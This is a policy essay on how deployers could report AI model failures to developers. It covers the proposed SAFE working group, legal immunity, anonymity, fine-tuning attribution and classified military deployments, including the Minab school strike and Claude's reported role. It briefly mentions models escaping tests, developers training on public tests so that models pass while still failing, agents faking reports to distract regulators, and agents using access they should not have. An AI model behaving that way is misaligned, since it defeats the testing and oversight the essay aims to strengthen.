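The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises that no single company or part of the industry will control SAFE's findings, and would let governments take part only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, objects to this in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Accascina once strayed into restricted airspace after mishearing a controller, and was willing to report it because the report went to NASA, a public body with no commercial interest. SAFE has no equivalent body to receive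 reports. Accascina accepts that industry can build a reporting system faster than governments can, but wants public institutions to help design its categories and tests from the start. Accascina would also keep reports confidential but publish the lessons, with narrow and temporary exceptions that the company involved could not decide alone.

The foundation's promise would prevent one company from dominating SAFE, but all the members might prefer to keep an embarrassing finding quiet. INPO works alongside a regulator with its own inspectors, but most AI deployers have no such regulator for their models.

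SAFE also offers no immunity. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter article, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and warns that a lawyer could demand the evidence members preserve. A court could demand the hospital's logs without SAFE, but SAFE would make the hospital keep logs it might otherwise have routinely deleted, and write a confidential report that no privilege protects. A cautious lawyer would probably object more to the report than to the logs.

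Supporters have replied to this criticism. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, expects engineers, rather than lawyers, to shape the discussions, and contrasts SAFE with the SEC's four-day disclosure rule, which encourages companies to reveal as little as possible. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity so soon after several models had escaped from tests, and asked what SAFE could offer instead. Accascina called this a "very good point" and answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

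These replies do not remove the legal risk. Companies that welcome a proposal have not yet had to report anything under it, and the studies of cyberattacks found that lawyers often decided what engineers could write down. A scheme that expects a public report within 30 days also partly resembles the disclosure rules that Parnes criticises. The alliance cannot grant immunity, but it could ask developers that join to promise not to use reports against their customers.

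SAFE was still a request for comments in autumn 2026, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, so its deadlines did not yet bind anyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance as of August. A hospital that runs gpt-oss-120b could therefore report to SAFE without reaching OpenAI, the only company able to change the model. The three developers are planning a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Customers could reach the developers through that body if the developers agreed to let it take customer reports.

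### What a developer needs to reproduce the failure

The developer needs enough detail to reproduce the failure, whoever receives the hospital's report. Without it, the developer cannot find the cause or check that a repair works. The last column gives invented answers for the hospital.

| Information | Why the developer needs it | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and file hash | A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does | Hashes of the original download and the fine-tuned file |
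| Compression | Storing each weight with fewer bits saves memory but can change the model's answers | 4 bits per weight instead of 16 |
| Fine-tuning | It may have caused the fault | 20,000 old discharge summaries, and the training settings |
| Instructions and settings | An instruction to be brief may encourage omissions | The standing instructions, the length limit and the setting for randomness |
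| Connected tools | The model may never have received the allergy | The program that fetches the patient's record |
| An input that triggers the fault | The developer can use it to test a repair | A record for an invented patient |
| How often the fault occurs | The model may fail only occasionally | 4 omissions in 200 attempts |

The last item prevents a common misunderstanding. If the model omits the allergy in 2% of attempts and the developer tries the input five times, the developer has a 90% chance of seeing no omissions (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). It might then blame the hospital for the error and close the report. The developer would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission.

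Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most reporting systems in the comparison collected only the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. For agents, Ezell and colleagues would also collect activity logs, documents describing the system, and information about its tools.

A longer form could discourage the nurse from reporting. The 12 forms have between seven and 53 fields. FLARE-AI requires six answers and allows up to 30, and it shows only the questions that fit the case. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that details that are hard to establish at first, such as how many people the failure harmed, could be optional or added later.

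The hospital can also have the nurse describe what went wrong while software automatically adds the hashes, settings and tool records. Justin Boitano, another Nvidia executive, compares the program that runs an AI agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it can observe everything the agent does. The hospital has to set up this automatic recording before a failure, since it may not be able to reconstruct the settings a month later.

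### When only three hospitals use the same setup

The details that help a developer reproduce a failure can also reveal who reported it. Suppose only three hospitals run a particular version of the model with the same compression and record system. If a report describes that setup but omits the hospital's name, anyone who knows the three has a one-in-three chance of guessing which one sent it. The date of a recent update might narrow the possibilities to one. A vaguer description, such as "a healthcare organisation using this family of models", might fit 60 organisations but would give the developer little help in reproducing the failure.

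Pustozerova and colleagues suggest giving different amounts of detail depending on whether a report is for publication, for reproducing a failure or for a court. They would generally replace free text with categories broad enough to contain many reports. The hospital's intermediary could then keep the full account, send the developer the technical details and publish only the category. But publishing only the category would leave out the kind of story that pilots learn a lot from in NASA's newsletter. Another doctor would learn more from "I was signing my fortieth draft of the shift" than from a ticked box marked "human oversight".

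An intermediary has three other ways to protect the hospital, each with a cost.

The intermediary could wait 30 days before releasing the report to the developer, as NASA does for railroads. If 50 hospitals have the fault and each has one omission a week, more than 200 further omissions would occur before the developer began work. An early warning about urgent hazards, like NASA's, would reduce that number. The delay also wouldn't hide a rare setup, since the same three hospitals would probably still be using it a month later.

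The intermediary could pool reports by waiting for several similar ones and releasing them together. The developer would also learn that the fault was not confined to one customer. But if one report arrives each month and the intermediary waits for five, the first hospital's report sits unused for four months. If only three hospitals use the setup and each reports once, the intermediary never releases their reports.

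**Rebuilt test cases.** The hospital or the intermediary could write a record for an invented patient, meant to make the model fail in the same way. This removes the patient's data and the hospital's writing style, but a clinician and an engineer might need days to do it well. The invented record may also lack whatever caused the failure, such as an unusual abbreviation. The hospital can check by running both records many times on its own system. If the model omits the allergy in 2% of attempts with the real record and never with the invented one, the invented record needs more work.

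A rebuilt case can also solve much of the problem of the rare setup, because the intermediary can run it on the original, uncompressed weights. If the model still fails, the developer can reproduce the fault without knowing the hospital's setup, so the intermediary can leave those details out. If the model fails only in the rare setup, the developer needs the details, but few other deployers are at risk. The intermediary could then ask the hospital for permission to reveal its setup, preferably after the developer has promised not to use the report against the hospital. The faults that threaten the most people can therefore often be reported with the least risk of identifying the hospital.

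An AI intermediary would also have to keep the hospital's contact details longer than NASA keeps a pilot's. It could delete them once the developer has confirmed a repair and the hospital has tested it. Until then, someone could steal them, or a court could demand them unless the law protects them from disclosure.

### Repairing copies the developer cannot update

If the fault is in the original weights, the developer has to reach the hospitals that have already downloaded them. It can start by publishing an advisory that describes the fault, the affected versions and a temporary remedy, such as checking each draft against the patient's allergy list. The CERT Coordination Center can also publish advisories and assign a fault a CVE number, a public identifier that security teams already track. A site that hosts the model could display the warning next to the download button.

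This system developed around security flaws in ordinary software, so an omitted allergy may not qualify for a CVE number. In Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that when an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue or identifier to publish, because the failure lies in the agent's behaviour. An advisory about such a failure has to describe what the model does and when, so that deployers can recognise it.

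The advisory should list the hashes of the affected files, but if a hospital has fine-tuned its copy, the hash will no longer match. The hospital will then need a record of the original download to tell that the advisory applies.

The developer can also release a new version. Each hospital would then have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing, and the new version might introduce other faults, so some hospitals will put off installing it. If 40 of the 50 affected hospitals see the advisory and half of those install the new version, 30 hospitals will still be using the faulty one.

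A test that other deployers can run may reach more of them. The developer or the intermediary could publish records for 200 invented patients, with a program that counts how many allergies the model leaves out. A hospital could run this on its own fine-tuned copy without telling anyone about the test or its results. SAFE's proposal includes reusable tests of this kind, recommended settings, and rules for detecting a failure.

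Once a test is public, a developer might train its next model on those 200 records, and the model could pass while still omitting allergies from other patients' summaries. The intermediary should therefore keep some records secret and replace the public ones from time to time. It also has to consider whether readers could misuse the test. Wei and Heim note that sharing safety hazards is essential for learning, while sharing security weaknesses carries risks. Nobody can do much harm with a record that makes a model omit an allergy, but a prompt that makes it reveal patients' records should stay private until deployers have had time to protect themselves.

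### When the deployer's fine-tuning caused the fault

The same test can help show where a fault came from. Suppose an engineer runs it 1,000 times on each of four versions of the model and counts the omissions. The table gives three hypothetical sets of results.

| Version | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, uncompressed | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Original, compressed | 22 | 1 | 18 |
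| Fine-tuned, uncompressed | 19 | 24 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, compressed | 21 | 23 | 20 |
| Likely source of the fault | Original weights | Fine-tuning | Compression |

If all four versions pass, the fault probably lies in the hospital's instructions or its connected tools. Real results may be less clear, because fine-tuning and compression can combine to cause a fault that neither causes alone.

The organisation that made the faulty change should normally repair it, since it has the necessary data and settings. If the hospital's fine-tuning is at fault, the hospital could add examples in which the summary always lists allergies, then train the model again. If a software company fine-tuned the model and sold it to the hospital, the report should go to that company first. Similarly, anyone who publishes a compressed copy of the weights should repair faults that the compression introduces. Reporting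 systems do not yet work well when a model passes through several organisations, and Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work.

The developer should still receive the finding. If ordinary fine-tuning on medical records often makes its model omit allergies, other hospitals will have the same problem, and the developer can warn them or publish a safer method. The developer bears more of the responsibility if the hospital followed the developer's fine-tuning instructions.

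The developer has an interest in blaming the hospital's changes, and the hospital has an interest in blaming the original weights. Both are more likely to accept a result from an intermediary that runs the test itself. The intermediary should report which version failed and leave legal fault to contracts, regulators and courts. If it ruled on fault, the hospital's lawyer would have another reason to advise against reporting.

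### Signs that the channel works

The number of reports is a poor measure of success, partly because some may be fake. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that AI agents are getting better at writing convincing false reports, and that attackers could use these to distract regulators from real incidents. An intermediary that knows who sent a report can check it more easily than one that accepts anonymous reports. Three other measures are better for judging whether reporters get anything back.

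The first is how long the developer takes to reply. Only a person's answer to the substance of the report should count as a reply, because an automatic acknowledgement can go out in a second. The intermediary should also time its own work, so that the developer is not blamed for a report that spent three weeks in the intermediary's queue.

The share of findings that the developer answers is harder to manipulate than the average reply time, as long as the total includes findings it ignored. Suppose an intermediary sends a developer 100 findings, and the developer answers 60 within 90 days, taking six days on average, and never answers the other 40. "60% answered within 90 days" would give a hospital a better idea of what to expect than "an average reply time of six days", which is true but misleading. The intermediary should also publish how many findings led to a repair, a workaround or a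 reasoned refusal.

Repeat reporting is the best sign that deployers find reporting worthwhile. A hospital may have nothing more to report because the developer fixed the fault, so the intermediary should ask hospitals whether they have seen further failures that they didn't report. Suppose 18 of 30 hospitals that received a useful answer to their first report also reported their next failure, compared with only six of 30 that heard nothing. Answers would seem to encourage reporting, but well-run hospitals might write clearer reports, which are easier to answer, and also report more often anyway. The intermediary could test this by sending monthly progress updates to a randomly chosen half of the hospitals and comparing how many in each half report again.

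## Reporting failures from classified deployments

Unlike the hospital, which can report a fault against its lawyer's advice, a military unit or an intelligence agency often cannot decide on its own to report one. The prompt, the output and sometimes the fact that it uses a particular model may be classified, so even willing staff need official permission to tell the developer anything.

### Why a promise not to punish does not permit disclosure

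Suppose an analyst uses a language model on an air-gapped military network to summarise intelligence reports. The model sometimes drops the word "unconfirmed", so a rumour reads like a fact. The analyst notices before anyone acts on the summary. This is a near miss, like the hospital's missing allergy, and the same fault in the original weights could have caused both.

The analyst's commander could promise not to discipline anyone over the near miss, but that promise would not permit the analyst to send the prompt to the developer. Only an official with authority over the information can give that permission, and sending the prompt without it can be a crime. Immunity can therefore encourage reports to the developer only from people who are already allowed to make them.

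The developer may also be unable to receive the report. Executive Order 13526 (2009) sets three conditions for seeing classified information: a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know", which means the person's official work requires that particular information. An engineer with a clearance for one project may have no need to know about another. An engineer who reads the analyst's report cannot repeat it to uncleared colleagues, who may be training the next model.

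The developer of a closed model can see as little of a classified deployment as the developer of an open-weight model sees of a self-hosted one. If an agency runs a closed model on its own classified network, the developer still owns the weights, but the agency keeps the logs. Another contractor may have built the software around the model, and the developer may have no direct contact with the people who use it.

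### Secrets and embarrassments

The same executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. The ban is hard to enforce because outsiders cannot read a document to check why officials classified it.

Checking whether an accident report needed to be secret can take decades. In 1948, an Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia, killing nine people, three of them civilians. The civilians' widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused because the aircraft had been testing secret equipment, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the families obtained it about half a century after the crash, they found evidence of poor maintenance and little about the secret equipment. They asked the courts to reopen the case,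 but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2005, accepting that even ordinary details of the bomber could reasonably have seemed worth protecting at the time.

Much over-classification probably comes from caution rather than a wish to conceal. Officials may lose their careers for releasing a real secret but rarely suffer for withholding a harmless document. In 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, estimated before Congress that about half of classified information did not need to be classified.

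A reporting scheme can separate secrecy from embarrassment by assessing what an adversary would gain from each fact rather than from the whole report. Suppose an analyst finds that a model drops the word "unconfirmed" when summarising intelligence reports. The intelligence reports are secret because they could expose an informant. The model's habit is a harder case, because an enemy who knew about it could plant rumours, but the developer has to know about it to correct it. If the analyst's unit had used the summaries for three months without checking them, disclosing that would mainly embarrass the unit.

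### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts are higher.

US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to help find "points of interest" and speed up decisions, according to Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, told Chang in June that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the strike. Anthropic did not have access to that information. He still thought the military had followed the company's principle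 that a human makes the final decision.

The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that Amodei could not know whether anyone had followed the principle if he did not know how the military had used the model. He may have been relying on the military's general practice, but he had no record of this strike to check that practice against.

The public evidence points mainly to outdated data. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to a preliminary military finding, the United States was responsible for the strike on the school. Central Command officers had derived the target's coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school as a military building. The building had once belonged to the neighboring naval base but was fenced off at some point between 2013 and 2016. Investigators considered whether AI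 was to blame, but officials thought human error was more likely and said that Claude does not directly create targets.

Later accounts gave software a larger role. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the target-development platform itself contained alerts. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly listed reliance on Maven among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gave a similar account and reported Palantir's position that there was no evidence its software was at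 fault.

These accounts can all be true. Officers who trust a platform too much are making a human error, even if the software works as designed. None of the accounts shows that Claude made a mistake, or that anyone used it on this target.

The Pentagon has given Airwars's researchers and the public no full account of the attack, saying only that it "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base. As of June, the Pentagon had not officially admitted harming civilians. AP (2026) reported that President Trump said that month he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

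### What Anthropic would need to know

The developer's fix depends on which of these happened. If Claude had nothing to do with the school, Anthropic has nothing to correct. If Claude accurately passed on the old label, the remedy is probably a better database, or a display that makes the age of the data hard to miss. Claude may also have had evidence that the building was a school, or that the data was old, and left it out. Only this last possibility would clearly require a change to the model, and there is no public evidence for it.

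Anthropic could choose between these without learning where the intelligence came from or how the military selects targets. It would need to know whether Claude processed information about the school and, if so, whether its output left out or distorted anything important. Even the first answer might help an adversary, but much less than the full record would.

Outsiders have meanwhile had to guess at Claude's role. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, counts the strike as involving Claude but acknowledges that the model's exact use is uncertain. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from a German technology news site, concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role. A deployer's silence can therefore keep a developer from learning of its model's failures and also leave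 it under suspicion for failures the model did not cause.

Asking questions can also damage a developer's relationship with its customer. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic contacted Palantir after an earlier military raid, a Palantir executive took this as disapproval of Claude's use in the raid and passed the details to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied discussing Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, and said its talks with industry partners had covered only routine technical matters. Whichever account is right, a developer that expects its questions to offend a customer may stop asking them.

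It is unclear how much of the silence about Minab comes from secrecy and how much from a long review or embarrassment. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT, a California broadcaster, said the later delay was due to a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) cites reporting that an analyst had questioned the building's label as early as 2019. Investigating that history might take months. But The New York Times also found that officials felt uneasy about findings that contradicted the president, who had blamed Iran.

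Congress has more power than Anthropic to break the secrecy around classified deployments. In July, lawmakers demanded the complete, unredacted investigation in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee also approved a defence bill that would restrict Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until he released the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. Members of Congress can read classified findings but cannot pass them to an uncleared engineer, so congressional oversight does not by itself inform the developer of a fault.

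### Which rules apply

The EU's AI Act would not have required a report. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a public body or a company. If a police force later adopts a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. If the hospital and an army found the same fault in the same weights, only the hospital could have a duty under the Act to report it.

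American rules are scattered, and they mostly send information upwards within the government:

- The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system.
- A separate framework for national-security AI, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024, told agencies to have procedures for reporting and investigating misuse of AI. President Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies in January 2025, so anyone designing a scheme should ask the agency which terms it still applies.
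- The Pentagon's law-of-war directive requires personnel to report possible violations through the chain of command. It covers the conduct of operations, whatever tools they involve, and a near miss like the analyst's would not qualify.
- Pentagon contracts commonly require contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but a wrong answer from a model that nobody has attacked is not a cyber incident.

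California's SB 53 adds little, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. None of these rules requires the analyst to tell the developer that its model drops the word "unconfirmed", or provides a lawful way to do so.

A channel for reporting failures to the developer helps only if someone on the classified side is looking for them, and the capacity to investigate has also shrunk. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Hegseth had dramatically cut back a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine made the decision.

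### The military's safety privilege

The US military already has a way to learn from failures that people would prefer to hide. After a serious aircraft accident, it normally runs two investigations, one of which is a safety investigation to find the cause and prevent another accident. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that the military will use their statements only for safety, not to discipline them or settle claims. They can make a similar promise to companies that designed, built or maintained the equipment. The promise does not protect a witness who deliberately lies.

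A separate legal investigation collects evidence for lawsuits, discipline and the public. Its investigators can use the wreckage and flight data but not the confidential statements, so they have to interview the witnesses again. An airman might tell a safety investigator, "I skipped a step because we were short of people", but be much more guarded when a lawyer later asks about the same day.

The courts have protected this arrangement for more than 60 years. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the survivor of a B-25 crash wanted the Air Force's safety report for his lawsuit against a manufacturer over the aircraft's propellers. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Air Force's argument that witnesses would be less candid if their statements could appear in court, and that worse investigations would weaken the military. It protected the confidential statements and any conclusions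 drawn from them. But it held that the Air Force could hand over its mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage without harming future investigations.

*United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984) also blocked companies from getting the statements through public-records requests. An Air Force pilot who was severely injured while ejecting from a jet sued the companies that made his escape equipment, and the companies requested the confidential statements under the Freedom of Information Act. One came from the airman who had maintained the pilot's parachute and had an obvious reason to fear blame. A lower court ordered the statements released because Congress had not specifically mentioned this privilege when it passed the Act. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that a company that could not get a statement through a lawsuit should not be able to get it by filing a public-records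 request.

As with a hospital's privileged report, the most obvious objection is that injured people lose evidence. Service members generally cannot sue the government over injuries connected with their service, so they often sue manufacturers instead. An injured pilot may then lack statements that would have helped prove the equipment defective, and the manufacturer may lack statements suggesting that poor maintenance was to blame.

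The courts also relied on the Air Force's own view that confidentiality produces candour, and did not ask for measurements. A promise of confidentiality may still help even though the military can order its members to answer questions, because an order does much less to make a witness volunteer a mistake that nobody has asked about. ASRS's experience gives some support to the military's view, but nobody can test it directly by running the same accident investigation with and without the promise.

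A third difficulty is that the military investigates itself. The safety board may find that a general's decision contributed to a crash, and then depend on generals to act on the finding. The service also runs the legal investigation, which is supposed to provide an outside check.

The Minab inquiry lacks even this separation, as far as the public accounts show. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the investigation, and his officers had prepared the coordinates. The inquiry seems to cover both causes and responsibility. An officer who ignored an alert inside Maven would have good reason to say as little as possible.

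For AI, the privilege would address the analyst's fear of blame but not the classification of the prompt.

### A possible route to the developer and back

Other precedents show how to share information while protecting secrets. Intelligence agencies write "tearline" reports, in which the text below a marked line leaves out sensitive sources so that more people can read it. Agencies also warn companies about flaws in ordinary software. In January 2020, the National Security Agency told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and Microsoft fixed it without the agency having to describe its operations. No published proposal seems to combine these methods into a full channel for reporting AI failures, so the design that follows is built from precedents.

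The analyst first reports to a cleared intermediary on the classified network. The intermediary should be outside the analyst's chain of command and have no role in buying the model. A military safety centre would have clearances and experience with confidential interviews, while a civilian body such as NIST would have better contacts with developers. A joint team might therefore work best. This step fails if the analyst does not trust the team, or if the programme is so restricted that the team may not know about it.

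The intermediary then saves the logs and warns other cleared users to check for missing caveats. The warning can go out within hours because it stays on the classified side, and it may prevent more harm than the eventual repair. Suppose the model writes 100 summaries a day and drops "unconfirmed" from 6% of them, and the repair takes 150 days. Users would receive 900 faulty summaries before the repair, and without a warning they wouldn't know to check them.

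Next, the team tries to reproduce the fault using invented reports that contain no secrets. The table shows what the developer might receive.

| Classified original | Version for the developer |
|---|---|
| Intelligence reports about a real building | Invented news reports about a fictional town |
| The analyst's name, unit and location | Nothing |
| The model's version and settings | The same, if officials agree to release them |
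| "Unconfirmed" missing from 12 of 200 summaries | "Unconfirmed" missing from 11 of 200 invented summaries |
| The operation that the error could have affected | A grade, such as "could contribute to loss of life" |

The team may be unable to reproduce the fault because it depends on the secret material itself, such as an unusual report format. If the agency has fine-tuned the model on classified documents, the new weights will probably be classified too. The team can test the original weights instead, as with the hospital's model. If those weights do not have the fault, the team may never be able to reproduce it outside the classified network, and the agency will have to correct it with its own staff or the developer's cleared engineers.

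An official with authority to release the information then reviews the stripped version. Details that are harmless separately may reveal a secret when combined, and the executive order allows a collection to be classified for that reason. The official also has a strong incentive to refuse, for the same reasons that officials over-classify elsewhere. The scheme could set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, require a written reason for each deletion, and allow an appeal to someone outside the unit. The order already lets people who hold classified information challenge its classification, and requires agencies to protect them from retribution.

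Reviewers could also refuse if an adversary uses the same open-weight model, because the agency might want to exploit the fault rather than have it repaired. The US government already has a process for weighing this choice when it finds software flaws. An AI scheme would need a similar process, with someone representing hospitals and other civilian users of the model.

The developer runs the invented reports on its own copy and looks for a fix. The severity grade matters because the developer knows so little about the consequences that it might otherwise give the fault a low priority. The classified network may also still run a version that the developer has already replaced for its other customers, so developers should keep every version they have supplied to an air-gapped customer.

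To bring the repaired model back across the air gap, staff must check the files for malicious code, carry them to the classified network and obtain security approval before anyone uses them, which can take months. The customer may also refuse the new version for reasons unrelated to safety. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the resulting lawsuit was still ongoing in June. During such a dispute, a finished repair might never reach the analyst.

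Finally, the intermediary runs the repaired model on the analyst's original reports, which the developer has never seen. If all 200 summaries include "unconfirmed", the true failure rate is probably below 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 summaries without a failure. The developer cannot run this test, so the intermediary should send both the developer and the analyst a one-line result, "repaired" or "not repaired".
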